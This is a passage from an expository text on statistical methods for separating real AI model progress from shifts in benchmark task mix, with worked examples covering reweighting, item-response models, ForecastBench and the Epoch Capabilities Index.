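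In the easy/hard example, equal weights give a 3-point fall, from 60% to 57%, which matches Kitagawa's within-category part. *Same mortality change, different life expectancy change* (2026) states the general rule that Kitagawa's within-category part equals the difference between the two reweighted rates when the reference mix is the average of the two actual mixes. Here the easy shares are 30% and 70%, which average to 50%, so the average mix is the same as equal weights. If the shares did not average to 50%, equal weights and the average mix would give different answers.

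Anthropic (2026) made a similar adjustment in a study of people who use its Claude models. Those who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a conversation that Claude judged successful. The experienced users might have brought tasks that Claude does well. When Anthropic compared users within the same narrowly defined tasks, the gap shrank to about 3 points, so the task mix accounted for roughly two fifths of the original gap. Adding controls for the model, the kind of use and the country brought the gap back up to 4 points. Anthropic used a regression, which also has an implicit reference mix that gives the most weight to tasks both groups bring in large numbers.

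Direct standardisation needs a score for every category at every date, but developers sometimes publish only the overall average. Indirect standardisation, a weaker method, needs only that average, the mix behind it, and an older model's category scores. In the example, the older model would have averaged 68.0% on the second date's mix, and the newer one averaged 65.4%, 2.6 points lower. Each comparison uses the newer model's mix, so the differences found for two newer models are not comparable with each other. Keiding and Clayton quote Yule, who wrote in 1934 that the indirect method is "hardly a method of standardisation at all".

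### Choosing the reference mix

The table applies four reference mixes to the same scores. The last mix is for an organisation that expects 90% of its own tasks to be hard.

| Reference mix | Easy share | First date | Second date | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First date's mix | 30% | 52.0% | 48.6% | −3.4 |
| Last date's mix | 70% | 68.0% | 65.4% | −2.6 |
| Equal weights | 50% | 60.0% | 57.0% | −3.0 |
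| Mix of the intended use | 10% | 44.0% | 40.2% | −3.8 |

The levels differ by up to 25 points, but the changes differ by little more than 1. The choice of mix matters more when categories move in opposite directions. If easy tasks had gained 4 points and hard tasks had lost 2, the reweighted score would have fallen by 0.2 points on the first date's mix and risen by 2.2 on the last date's. An honest report would then give the gain and the loss separately. Kitagawa warned that no single summary can replace a comparison of the separate rates.

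Each of these mixes suits a different purpose. The first date's mix lets an analyst add new dates without revising old figures, but it may come to describe a test nobody cares about. The last date's mix is up to date, but every revision of the benchmark means recalculating the whole series. Equal weights need no information about actual use, and Yule discussed them as a neutral standard for death rates. But they depend on how someone drew up the categories, because splitting one category in two doubles its influence.

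The best reference mix for someone choosing a model is the mix of tasks they intend to use it for, if they know it. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* describes a test set for an imagined English-language legal chatbot, with questions that require legal knowledge, reasoning and free-form answers. Of the 15 models tested, Qwen3-30B-A3B did best on this set, while the larger Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B did best on a general set balanced by subject. The paper also warns that people could use custom mixes to report only the rankings they like. An analyst should therefore choose the reference mix before seeing the results, or at least show results for several mixes.

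Economists face the same choice when they measure inflation. The cost of a shopping basket changes when prices change or when people buy different things, so a price index holds the basket constant. The Laspeyres index uses the first year's basket and the Paasche index uses the last year's. They usually give different rates of inflation because people change what they buy. Fisher's "ideal" index is the geometric mean of the two, and Kitagawa borrowed it in 1964 for a version of her method that uses ratios instead of differences. In the easy/hard example, the Laspeyres ratio is 48.6/52.0 = 0.935 and the Paasche ratio is 65.4/68.0 = 0.962. Their geometric mean is 0.948, a relative fall of 5.2%.

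Demographers have long experience with this choice. Two expert workshops considered the choice of a standard population arbitrary and found that trends tend to look similar under any standard, according to the US health department (HHS, 1998). Comparisons between groups can still shift noticeably. The ratio of Black to white death rates in the United States is 1.6 under the 1940 age standard and 1.4 under the 2000 standard, which gives more weight to older people, among whom the gap is smaller. When the country adopted the 2000 standard, its health statistics agency, NCHS, recalculated death rates back to 1968 so that the change in weights would not look like a change in mortality. Benchmark maintainers who revise their weights could do the same for older models if they have kept the category scores.

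### Categories that exist at only one date

A newly added category has no score at the earlier date, so its within-category change can't be calculated. Wang and colleagues had this problem with kinds of job that appeared in only one of two periods. They applied the split only to the kinds present in both, with the weights rescaled to add up to one. They also reported how much of each period's data the shared kinds covered and how much the restricted result differed from the full one. The difference was never more than 0.0005, while the changes themselves reached 0.02, so leaving out the unshared kinds had little effect. In a benchmark that has replaced half its categories, the difference could be larger than the trend.

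The shared categories can also differ from one pair of dates to the next. As a check, Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the kinds of job that appeared in every quarter. This keeps the set constant along the whole trend line, but it discards more data.

Melitz and Polanec give a formula for the contribution of categories that appear in only one of the tests. Suppose 20% of the second test in the easy/hard example is now agentic tasks, on which the newer model scores 20%. The other 80% is still easy and hard tasks in a 70 to 30 ratio, on which it averages 65.4%. The overall average is 0.8 × 65.4 + 0.2 × 20 = 56.3%, up 4.3 points from 52.0%. The shared categories contribute +13.4 points, which split into −3.0 and +16.4 as before. The new category contributes 0.2 × (20 − 65.4) = −9.1 points.

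Their formula compares a new category with the shared categories at the second date, and a retired one with the shared categories at the first date. If maintainers retire a category that made up 20% of the test and had a score of 95%, while the rest averaged 60%, the average drops by 0.2 × (95 − 60) = 7 points.

One older method in effect counts a new category's missing earlier score as zero, so the category always seems to raise the average, even if the model does terribly on it. Another compares the new category with the overall average at the first date. That would put the contribution of the agentic tasks at 0.2 × (20 − 52) = −6.4 points and leave the shared categories with only +10.7. In data on Slovenian manufacturing, where productivity rose by 40% to 50% between 1995 and 2000, Melitz and Polanec attribute biases of as much as 10 percentage points of growth to the older methods.

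None of these formulas can show whether models have improved at the new tasks. The −9.1 points only reflect that the newer model finds agentic tasks harder than the others. The older model's score on agentic tasks is unknown and could be anything from 0% to 100%, so its average on a reference mix with 20% agentic tasks is uncertain by 20 points. If the new category's weight were 2%, the uncertainty would be only 2 points, which an analyst could reasonably accept. As long as the older model is still available, benchmark researchers can run it on the new tasks, an option that economists don't have when they study closed factories. When researchers can't run the older model, items that both tests share may still link the two.

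### Categories with very few items

Reweighting can give a lot of influence to a score based on a handful of items. If a model's answers are independent, the variance of a reweighted score is

Var(R) = Σ rₖ² aₖ(1 − aₖ)/nₖ,

where nₖ is the number of items in category k and the scores are written as proportions. In the earlier test of 90 algebra and 10 geometry questions, with scores of 80% and 40%, the standard error is 4.1 points if every question counts equally. Giving the two subjects equal weight raises it to 8.0 points, because ten geometry questions now determine half the score.

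One remedy is to merge small categories with similar ones. In its experiments, BenchHub combined categories with fewer than 80 sampled questions into a miscellaneous group within the same broad subject. Merging makes the score more precise, but the mix inside the merged group can then change unnoticed.

Another method is to give more weight to the categories with more precise scores. In 1954 the statistician William Cochran weighted the difference in each category by 1/(1/n + 1/n′), where n and n′ are the numbers of observations in the two groups. A category with 10 items at one date and 1,000 at the other gets a weight of about 10, because the smaller number limits how precisely we can measure the difference. This method works well for testing whether the categories share a common change. It works less well for measuring the size of a change that differs between categories, because the weights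 depend on how many items happened to be collected in each.

### Items with the wrong category label

Wrong labels do more damage than one might expect. Suppose that in the easy/hard example 10% of the easy tasks carry the label "hard" and 10% of the hard tasks carry the label "easy", at both dates. The overall averages stay the same, but the category scores change:

| | First date | Second date | Change |
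|---|---|---|---|
| Score on tasks labelled easy | 71.8% | 76.1% | +4.3 |
| Score on tasks labelled hard | 41.8% | 44.6% | +2.8 |

Both categories now seem to improve, although the model got worse at both kinds of task. The split gives +3.6 points within categories and +9.8 from the mix, instead of −3.0 and +16.4. This happens because the mix also changes within each labelled category. At the first date, 21% of the tasks labelled easy are really hard, but at the second only 5% are, because there are fewer hard tasks to mislabel. In this example, an error rate of just over 4% is enough to hide the decline.

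When items are misclassified, adjusting for their category can leave what epidemiologists call residual confounding. *Considerations related to vaping as a possible gateway into cigarette smoking* cites a warning that misclassification rates as low as 10% can prevent adequate adjustment. More than 10% of BenchHub's subject labels are wrong. When its developers deliberately corrupted 30% of the labels, the rankings of models within subjects still had a correlation of about 0.96 with the originals. This is reassuring for rankings on a fixed set of questions, but much less so for separating changes in performance from changes in mix, because the share of mislabelled items in a category can change over time.

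An analyst who knows the error rate can correct for it. Per 100 tasks at the first date, the model solves 24.4 labelled easy and 27.6 labelled hard. If x is the number of truly easy tasks solved and y the number of truly hard ones, then 0.9x + 0.1y = 24.4 and 0.1x + 0.9y = 27.6, so x = 24 and y = 28, as in the original example. The same method recovers the true shares of easy and hard tasks. It assumes the model solves mislabelled tasks as often as correctly labelled ones of the same true difficulty. To estimate the error rate, someone has to check a random sample of labels by hand, preferably from both dates.

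### Putting intervals on the two parts

The two parts are estimates, because the benchmark's items are only a sample of the tasks it could have contained. The bootstrap, a method that repeatedly resamples the data, gives each part an interval:

1. For each category and date, draw items at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set.
2. Recompute the category scores, the within-category part and the mix effect.
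3. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results for each part.

If both models answered some of the same items, the analyst should draw each shared item once and keep its two results together. Questions that depend on one another, such as several about the same text, should also stay together. These steps hold the weights constant, which makes sense when maintainers choose the mix. If the mix depends on chance, as with questions that users send in, the analyst should draw from the whole set at each date so that the weights vary too.

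With 1,000 tasks at each date and none in common, the intervals in the example run from about +14.7 to +18.1 points for the mix effect and from about −7.3 to +1.3 points for the within-category part. This would be clear evidence that the mix raised the average, but not that the model had become worse. Showing a 3-point decline would take about 2,000 tasks at each date. If the mix were also random, the margin on the mix effect would grow from about 1.7 to 2.4 points.

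The bootstrap is unreliable for small categories. If a model solves all 8 tasks in a category, every resample also has a score of 100%, so the estimated uncertainty is zero. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports simulations of right-or-wrong scores in which bootstrap intervals contained the true average only 69% of the time with 15 items and 91% with 100. The Wilson interval, a formula for proportions, contained it about 95% of the time at both sizes. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also finds that bootstrap intervals and intervals based on the normal distribution perform poorly on small tests, and recommends Bayesian intervals among the alternatives.

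In a Bayesian version of the split, the analyst draws each category score from a beta distribution instead of resampling items. The distribution has parameters 1 + s and 1 + f, where s and f are the numbers of successes and failures in that category. The analyst then recomputes both parts of the split from each set of draws. For a category with 8 successes and no failures, 95% of the draws fall between about 66% and 99.7%, and this uncertainty carries through to both parts.

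## Comparing models that were given different tasks

Reweighting needs a score for every category, and it can't correct for items that get harder or easier within a category. When analysts collect scores from many publishers, most of the results they need may not exist. They then have to base the comparison on the individual items, or whole benchmarks treated as items, that models share.

The simplest method is to compare the models only on the tasks they all attempted. Regression and item-response methods also use the other tasks, but they require assumptions about how each model would have done on tasks it never attempted.

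### Keeping only the shared items

The common subset is the set of items that every compared model answered in the same form. Each model's score covers identical items, so the task mix is also identical, however the items are divided into categories. A difference between two scores on a common subset therefore can't be a mix effect. The comparison of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 204 astronomy questions without images used a common subset.

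The guarantee covers only the remaining items, which may be few. If each LiveBench update removed the oldest sixth of the questions, two models tested three updates apart would share half their questions, and two tested six apart would share none. Adding models also shrinks the subset. If each model lacks results for a random 5% of the items, 20 models have about 36% of the items in common, and 60 models less than 5%.

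ForecastBench is a benchmark on which AI models estimate the probability of future events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, its newest models answered none of the same questions as its original sample of superforecasters, who are people with outstanding forecasting records.

A common subset also becomes less useful over time. The items given to both old and new models are the old ones, which are the most likely to have leaked into training data. They may also be too easy. If the older model already solves 90% of them, a newer model can gain at most 10 points.

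Maintainers can bias the subset by choosing which items to keep. Suppose an older model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 items and fails 50 of them, and the maintainers keep only those 50. Its recorded score on the remaining items is 0%, while a new model of the same ability would score about 50%. Rerunning the older model on those items would remove this false gain.

### One effect per model and one per item

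A regression can combine many partial overlaps. It describes the score of model m on item i as

yₘᵢ = cₘ + eᵢ + error,

where cₘ is the effect of the model and eᵢ is the easiness of the item. Suppose model X took tasks A and B, and model Y took tasks B and C.

| | Task A | Task B | Task C | Raw mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90% | 50% | – | 70% |
| Model Y | – | 60% | 30% | 45% |

X is 25 points ahead of Y on the raw means but 10 points behind in the regression. If X's effect is set to zero, task A has an easiness of 90 and task B has an easiness of 50. Y's 60% on B then gives Y an effect of 10, and its 30% on C gives that task an easiness of 20. These values fit all four scores exactly. They also imply that Y would have scored 100% on A and X would have scored 20% on C, so over all three tasks Y would average 63.3% and X 53.3%. X has the higher raw mean because it took the easiest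 task while Y took the hardest.

Y's lead depends only on the scores on task B. If X had scored 20% on A instead of 90%, the regression would have estimated that A was a hard task, and Y would still be 10 points ahead. But if Y had scored 45% on B, it would be 5 points behind. The uncertainty in the lead also depends only on B, however many items A and C contain. If B has 100 items and the answers are independent, the standard error of the lead is 7 points, so a 95% interval runs from about −4 to +24 points.

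Shared tasks can also connect models in a chain. If a third model, Z, scores 50% on C and 20% on a new task D, it is 20 points ahead of Y on C. The regression then puts Z 30 points ahead of X, although X and Z have no task in common. With 100 items in C as well, the standard error of that lead is 9.7 points. If no chain connects two models, the regression can't compare them.

The method assumes that Y would lead X by the same 10 points on every task. If task A requires vision and Y can't read images, the prediction of 100% is badly wrong, and analysts couldn't tell from the four scores. They can test the assumption only when two models share several tasks, by checking whether the lead is similar on each.

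Missing results can also mislead when a developer publishes only the scores from the benchmarks on which its model did unusually well. Item effects correct for a developer testing its model on easy benchmarks, but not for this kind of selection.

Differences between items can be far larger than differences between models. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variation in seven models' forecasting scores to the question and 0.5% to the model. Seven models are too few to estimate the model's share precisely. Even so, a slightly easier set of questions could change a model's average score more than a real difference in skill would.

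### Difficulty-adjusted forecasts

ForecastBench relies on item effects for this reason. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain that raw Brier scores stopped giving a fair ranking once forecasters answered different questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes the replacement, which for question i is

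adjusted scoreᵢ = (pᵢ − oᵢ)² − γᵢ + γ̄,

where γᵢ is the estimated difficulty of the question and γ̄ is a reference average. A 60% forecast for an event that happens has a raw score of 0.16. If γ̄ is 0.15, the adjusted score is 0.06 on a hard question with a difficulty of 0.25, and 0.26 on an easy one with a difficulty of 0.05.

Half of the questions come from data series such as inflation rates, and for these the institute estimates γᵢ by a regression with one effect per forecaster and one per question. The other half come from prediction platforms. On the leaderboard that compares AI systems with superforecasters, γᵢ for these questions is the Brier score of the market's forecast. Since there is a market forecast for every one of these questions, no chain of intermediate models is needed. But comparing scores across years then assumes that market forecasts did not get better or worse.

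When Bastani and colleagues published their results, the best AI model, GPT-4.5, had an adjusted score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters, but they had answered none of the same questions. By July 2026 several AI systems had probably caught up, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute warned that the statistical extrapolation grows less reliable over time, because the superforecasters had last made predictions in 2024. It planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, but it is right to object, in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, that the comparison is not head-to-head.

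The adjustment assumes that a question 0.1 harder for the market is also 0.1 harder for everyone else. Dominus (2026), an independent analyst, tested this on the market questions in *The Copier Line* and found that the average forecaster's score worsens by only about 0.067. The adjustment therefore overstates the performance of forecasters who get harder questions. The bias hardly matters in this case, because correcting for the superforecasters' different mix of questions changes their score by 0.0006, while their lead over the market is 0.0173.

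Dominus also found a false trend in the index that the leaderboard has shown since March 2026, which is 100 × (1 − √adjusted score). On market questions, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 in four months, although they made no new forecasts. The reference average γ̄ had risen by 36.9% as harder questions entered the pool. All forecasters share the same γ̄ on any one day, so the index can rank them, but a plot of it over time reflects both their skill and the difficulty of the pool. Fixing γ̄ at one value would solve the problem, much as a reference mix does for category weights.

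### Item-response models

An additive regression can predict impossible scores. If Y had scored 65% on task B, its predicted score on task A would have been 105%. Item-response models, which come from educational testing, replace the straight line with a curve that levels off near 0% and 100%. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, use a common version in which the probability that model m succeeds on item i is

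Pₘᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−aᵢ(θₘ − bᵢ))).

Here θₘ is the model's ability, bᵢ is the item's difficulty and aᵢ is the item's slope. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. One extra unit of ability raises that probability to 73% if the slope is 1 and to 88% if the slope is 2. METR's time-horizon model uses a similar curve, with human completion time in place of an estimated difficulty.

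With a slope of 1 on every task, a gap in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor everywhere. On task B, X has odds of 1 to 1 and Y has odds of 1.5 to 1. Y's predicted odds on task A are therefore 1.5 times X's odds of 9 to 1, which gives a score of 93%. The same ratio gives X a predicted score of 22% on task C. Y leads by 10 points on B, 8 on C and only 3 on A, where both models are close to the maximum score. The average lead is 7 points, compared with 10 from the regression, and this estimate of the lead still depends on B alone.

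Ability has no natural zero, so shared items have to link the scales of different tests. Suppose analysts fit one test with older models and another with newer ones, setting zero on each scale at the average ability of that test's models. Three items appear in both tests. Their difficulties are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 on the older scale and −0.7, −0.2 and 0.3 on the newer one. Each item is 1.2 units lower on the newer scale because the newer models are better on average. Adding 1.2 to every value on the newer scale aligns the two, so a newer model with an ability of 0.4 is at 1.6 on the older scale. Analysts can also fit all the results at once, and the shared items still link the two tests.

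A bad link distorts every comparison that depends on it. If the third item had leaked into the newer models' training data and seemed 1.5 units easier as a result, the average shift would be 1.7 instead of 1.2, and every newer model would look 0.5 units better than it is. An analyst could notice the problem by comparing the three items' shifts of 1.2, 1.2 and 2.7, but not if the models shared only one item.

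The slopes also act as weights. Among models that answered the same items, the ability estimate depends only on the sum of the slopes of the items each model got right, so an item with a slope of 2 counts twice as much as one with a slope of 1. Items that closely follow the overall ranking of models get steep slopes, so a category that develops differently from the rest tends to get shallow ones. It then has less influence on the result, even though nobody chose to give it less weight.

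Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that slopes vary about tenfold within each of eight safety benchmarks. Slopes are hard to estimate because the study had only 192 models, while exams for people have thousands of test-takers. When the researchers used half of the models to pick the 25 steepest items on one benchmark, those items kept only 28% of their slope in the other half. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates toward typical values raised this to 68%.

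### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known use of this approach for tracking AI progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who treat each benchmark as a single item and predict a model's average score on it as

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))),

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and α is its slope. They fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index uses different units. As *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains, it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

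Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible results were missing. Old and new models rarely took the same tests, because benchmarks become too easy within a few years or even months. They can still be compared through models released in between, which share some tests with each group. The fit gives GPT-4 a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. From these values, the formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 4, it would predict about 12% and 90%. A trend line drawn in capability units can therefore continue after a benchmark has become too easy to separate newer models.

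The estimated capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Growth also appeared to speed up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The acceleration is less certain than the rise, because the same procedure also detected one in 38% of simulations that had no acceleration.

Splitting one benchmark in two would roughly double its influence on the index, as it would with equal category weights. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well. Many of the scores come from outside sources that ran different models with different software, so some links join results that are not in the same form.

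### One ability or several

A single capability number makes sense only if models that improve on some benchmarks also improve on the others. The formula predicts scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explains on average 81% of the variation between models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions between the Epoch index and a measure built from a different set of benchmarks. Part of that agreement is unsurprising, because any two measures that rise from one generation of models to the next will be correlated.

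Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for further dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture the most variation. The first component captures about half of the variation and gives every benchmark listed a positive weight of similar size. The second, which is only borderline significant, is high for models that do well on agentic tasks but worse on vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness". The remaining components look like noise. Epoch AI filled in a model's missing scores from the five most similar models, which may have made the data look more uniform than they are.

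According to Epoch AI, one dominant component can arise in two ways. A single underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or developers may work on many separate abilities at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in either case, but if the abilities are separate, a category that developers neglect could stall while the index keeps rising. Epoch AI takes the existence of the second component as weak evidence for separate abilities.

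The number of dimensions also depends on which benchmarks are included. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, fits an item-response model with several abilities to the answers of 100 models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. It reports two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety, which emerged without any information about what each benchmark was supposed to measure.

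Two of the safety benchmarks correlate strongly with the reasoning dimension. BBQ, a test of social bias, has a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning and almost none with safety. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems, and a model scores well by lacking that knowledge or refusing to share it. Its correlation with reasoning is −0.89, and its correlation with safety is not statistically significant.

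Benchmarks whose scores depend on reasoning ability can produce a false trend in a safety average. Suppose an average gives ten safety benchmarks equal weight, and a new model differs from its predecessor only in being better at reasoning. A 30-point drop in its WMDP score would lower the average by 3 points, and a 20-point rise in its BBQ score would raise it by 2. Neither change has much to do with how the model responds to harmful requests.

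Estimating two abilities for each model improves predictions for individual questions. BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of the answers Ai2 had held back, compared with 70% for a method that used only a model's average on the benchmark. But the plain average was slightly better at ranking models on randomly held-back questions. The models all date from March 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may show a different pattern.

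Safety benchmarks alone can measure several dimensions. In the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, one factor explains 47% of the variation between models and fits poorly, while three factors explain 77%. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests have strong negative correlations with those that reward answering harmless ones. Epoch AI's first component explains a similar share of variation, "about half", but the two studies reach different conclusions. Their methods differ, and the remaining variation is mostly noise in Epoch AI's data but has a clear structure in the safety data. The share of variation that one dimension explains is therefore not enough to justify a single score.

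Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, ran the largest test of these structures, using more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures and preferred one with a strong general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark. They rejected both a single ability and six independent ones. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) similarly combines general and specific abilities and reports more reliable rankings on that leaderboard than simpler methods produce.

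In the analysis by Hardy and colleagues, the general ability rises steadily with model size, but some specific abilities hardly change. Instruction tuning is associated with a higher specific ability on IFEval, which tests following instructions, and a lower one on MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories. A rise in the general ability can therefore support a broad claim of progress, but it doesn't show that every category improved.

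Rankings at the top are less reliable. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by general ability and adjusted for factors such as who had submitted them, about 90% of the leaderboard's top 10% stayed in the top 10%, but only one model from its top 1% stayed in the top 1%. As with the SuperGLUE models, many entries are variants of the same few designs.

Adding dimensions is not always practical. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) tried to fit two abilities to each of 15 small benchmarks. A standard check compares repeated runs of the same fit and should give a value close to 1. For 14 of the 15 benchmarks it was 1.48 or higher, so the runs had not settled on the same answer. Fitting several abilities also requires more links between tests, because shared algebra items can't connect two tests' scales for coding.

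### Items that are easier for one family of models

Even within a category, an item may be easier for one family of models, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, than for others of equal ability. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning. In the example with tasks A, B and C, suppose B is easier for Y's family than its ability would suggest, which raises Y's score on B from 50% to 60%. Y's true lead is then zero, but the regression and the item-response model would both treat the 10 points as general ability and carry them over to A and C.

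In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) measured how often models with close scores change order when a benchmark keeps only half its items. They added a term for each combination of item and model family to an item-response model, then kept the half of each benchmark's items with the smallest differences between families. They weighted those items to keep the same mix of subjects and difficulty. They then counted how many pairs of models changed order, using only pairs from different families whose original scores were within one point of each other. For comparison, they used random halves with the same mix.

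| Benchmark | Pairs reversed, items with small family differences | Pairs reversed, random items (median) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On four of the five benchmarks, the choice of items reversed the order of far more pairs of models with close scores than chance would. Fixing the category weights did not prevent this, because the items within each category still changed. Pairs from the same family also reversed about 10 percentage points more often than with random items, so family differences explain only part of the effect. The overall rankings barely changed, with correlations of at least 0.90, and no family had an advantage on every benchmark.

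An item can be fair even if it shows a large difference between model families. Llama models may be better at what the item tests, in which case removing it would hide a real strength. Zheng and Yang tried to allow for differences in ability first. They chose how many dimensions to use based on accuracy on held-back answers, which led to 8 for WinoGrande and 128 for MMLU. They use these dimensions to aid prediction and do not interpret them as separate skills.

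Differences between model families can distort a trend when the leading family changes or when its results are incomplete. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models do better than their formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. If the first published results for a new Claude model are mostly from coding benchmarks, its score on the index will probably start too high and fall as results from image benchmarks arrive.

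## When per-category results support an average

If a reference mix or a common subset keeps the weights the same at both dates, the average can rise only if at least one category's score does, and one may be enough. A large gain in geometry alone could raise a mathematics average by 6 points, though readers might take that figure to mean that models also got better at algebra and probability. Per-category consistency is the degree to which category scores move in the same direction as the average, and by similar amounts.

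### Three strengths of consistency

The strictest standard, similar size, requires every category to change by about as much as the average, within a tolerance the analyst sets in advance, such as 2 points. A weaker standard, same direction, requires only that every category rises or that every category falls. An even weaker standard, leave-one-out survival, requires the average to keep its direction when the analyst drops any one category and rescales the other weights to add up to one.

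In each row of this table, four equally weighted categories have an average gain of 6 points.

| Strongest standard met | Changes in the four categories | Range over all possible weights | Smallest gain with one category left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar size | +5, +6, +6, +7 | +5 to +7 | +5.7 |
| Same direction | +1, +2, +9, +12 | +1 to +12 | +4.0 |
| Leave-one-out survival | −3, +5, +9, +13 | −3 to +13 | +3.7 |
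| None | −2, −1, +1, +26 | −2 to +26 | −0.7 |

A trend that meets one standard also meets the weaker ones. If every category's gain is within 2 points of an average gain of 6, then every category rose. If every category rose, the average of any three also rose.

If every category improved by a similar amount, a reader can apply the average gain to each one, and the choice of weights hardly matters. If every category improved but by different amounts, the results support the claim that models got better at everything in the test, but not a claim about how much. If the average still rises when any one category is left out, that only rules out a single category having produced the trend. For example, changes of −3, −3, +15 and +15 average +6, and the average stays positive whichever category is left out, although half the categories fell.

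### When the weights decide the sign

The sign of a trend in the average is independent of the weights exactly when all categories move in the same direction. If the score in category k changes by dₖ and the weights wₖ stay fixed, the average changes by Σ wₖdₖ. This sum is non-negative under every set of weights if and only if no category falls.

If no dₖ is negative, the sum has no negative terms, so the average can't fall. Conversely, suppose category j fell. Giving it all the weight makes the change in the average equal to dⱼ, which is negative. The average can also fall when every category has some weight. If category j has a weight of 1 − ε and the others share ε, the change is at most (1 − ε)dⱼ + εM, where M is the largest change in any category, and this is negative once ε is small enough.

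Suppose one category gains 10 points and another loses 5. If the first has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the average changes by 10w − 5(1 − w) = 15w − 5. It rises if w is more than a third and falls if w is less. Two analysts with the same category scores can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the model improved, without either making a mistake, if they weight the categories differently.

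Economists face this problem with the Human Development Index, which combines measures of income, education and health into one number for each country. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009), in *Rank robustness of composite indices*, showed that some country rankings hold under any change of weights while others are fragile. But requiring a result to hold under every possible set of weights is a severe test. In later work on whether countries had improved over time, Seth and McGillivray assumed that people could at least agree on a minimum and maximum weight for each component, and tested whether the improvement held within those limits.

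The same approach works for benchmarks. If everyone agrees that the category that gained 10 points deserves between 40% and 60% of the weight, the average rises by between 1 and 4 points, and people disagree only about the size of the gain. If the agreed range is 20% to 50%, the change runs from −2 to +2.5 points, so the average could rise or fall. With more categories, an analyst can find the worst case by giving each category its minimum weight, then assigning the remaining weight to the categories with the worst changes first, up to each one's maximum. For the changes −3, +5, +9 and +13, with each weight between 15% and 40%, the worst case is 0.40 × (−3) + 0.30 × 5 + 0.15 × 9 + 0.15 × 13 = +3.6 points. The average therefore rises under any weights within those limits, even though one category fell.

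### What each category contributes

Category k contributes wₖdₖ to the change in the average. A table of these contributions shows whether one category accounts for most of the trend. The next table uses results from Uzunoğlu and colleagues for two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model on the 102 college physics questions in MMLU. An algorithm grouped the questions into subdomains, and a language model named the groups.

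| Subdomain | Questions | Solved by Qwen3-8B | Solved by Qwen3-14B | Change in score | Contribution to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum mechanics | 23 | 16 | 17 | +4.3 | +1.0 |
| Classical physics | 21 | 11 | 13 | +9.5 | +2.0 |
| Physics phenomena and application | 17 | 3 | 10 | +41.2 | +6.9 |
| Special relativity | 14 | 7 | 8 | +7.1 | +1.0 |
| Solid state physics | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
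| Thermodynamics | 9 | 5 | 7 | +22.2 | +2.0 |
| Electromagnetism | 6 | 5 | 4 | −16.7 | −1.0 |
| All | 102 | 59 | 71 | +11.8 | +11.8 |

The larger model solved 12 more questions, and 7 of them came from the phenomena subdomain, which has a sixth of the weight. That subdomain has the vaguest name, so it is hard to say what the larger model is better at. If D is the change in the average, and category j has weight wⱼ and change dⱼ, leaving out that category gives a change of (D − wⱼdⱼ)/(1 − wⱼ). Without the phenomena questions, the gain is (11.8 − 6.9)/(1 − 0.167) = 5.9 points, half the original. The average still rises if any one subdomain is left out, but the result fails the same-direction standard because of electromagnetism.

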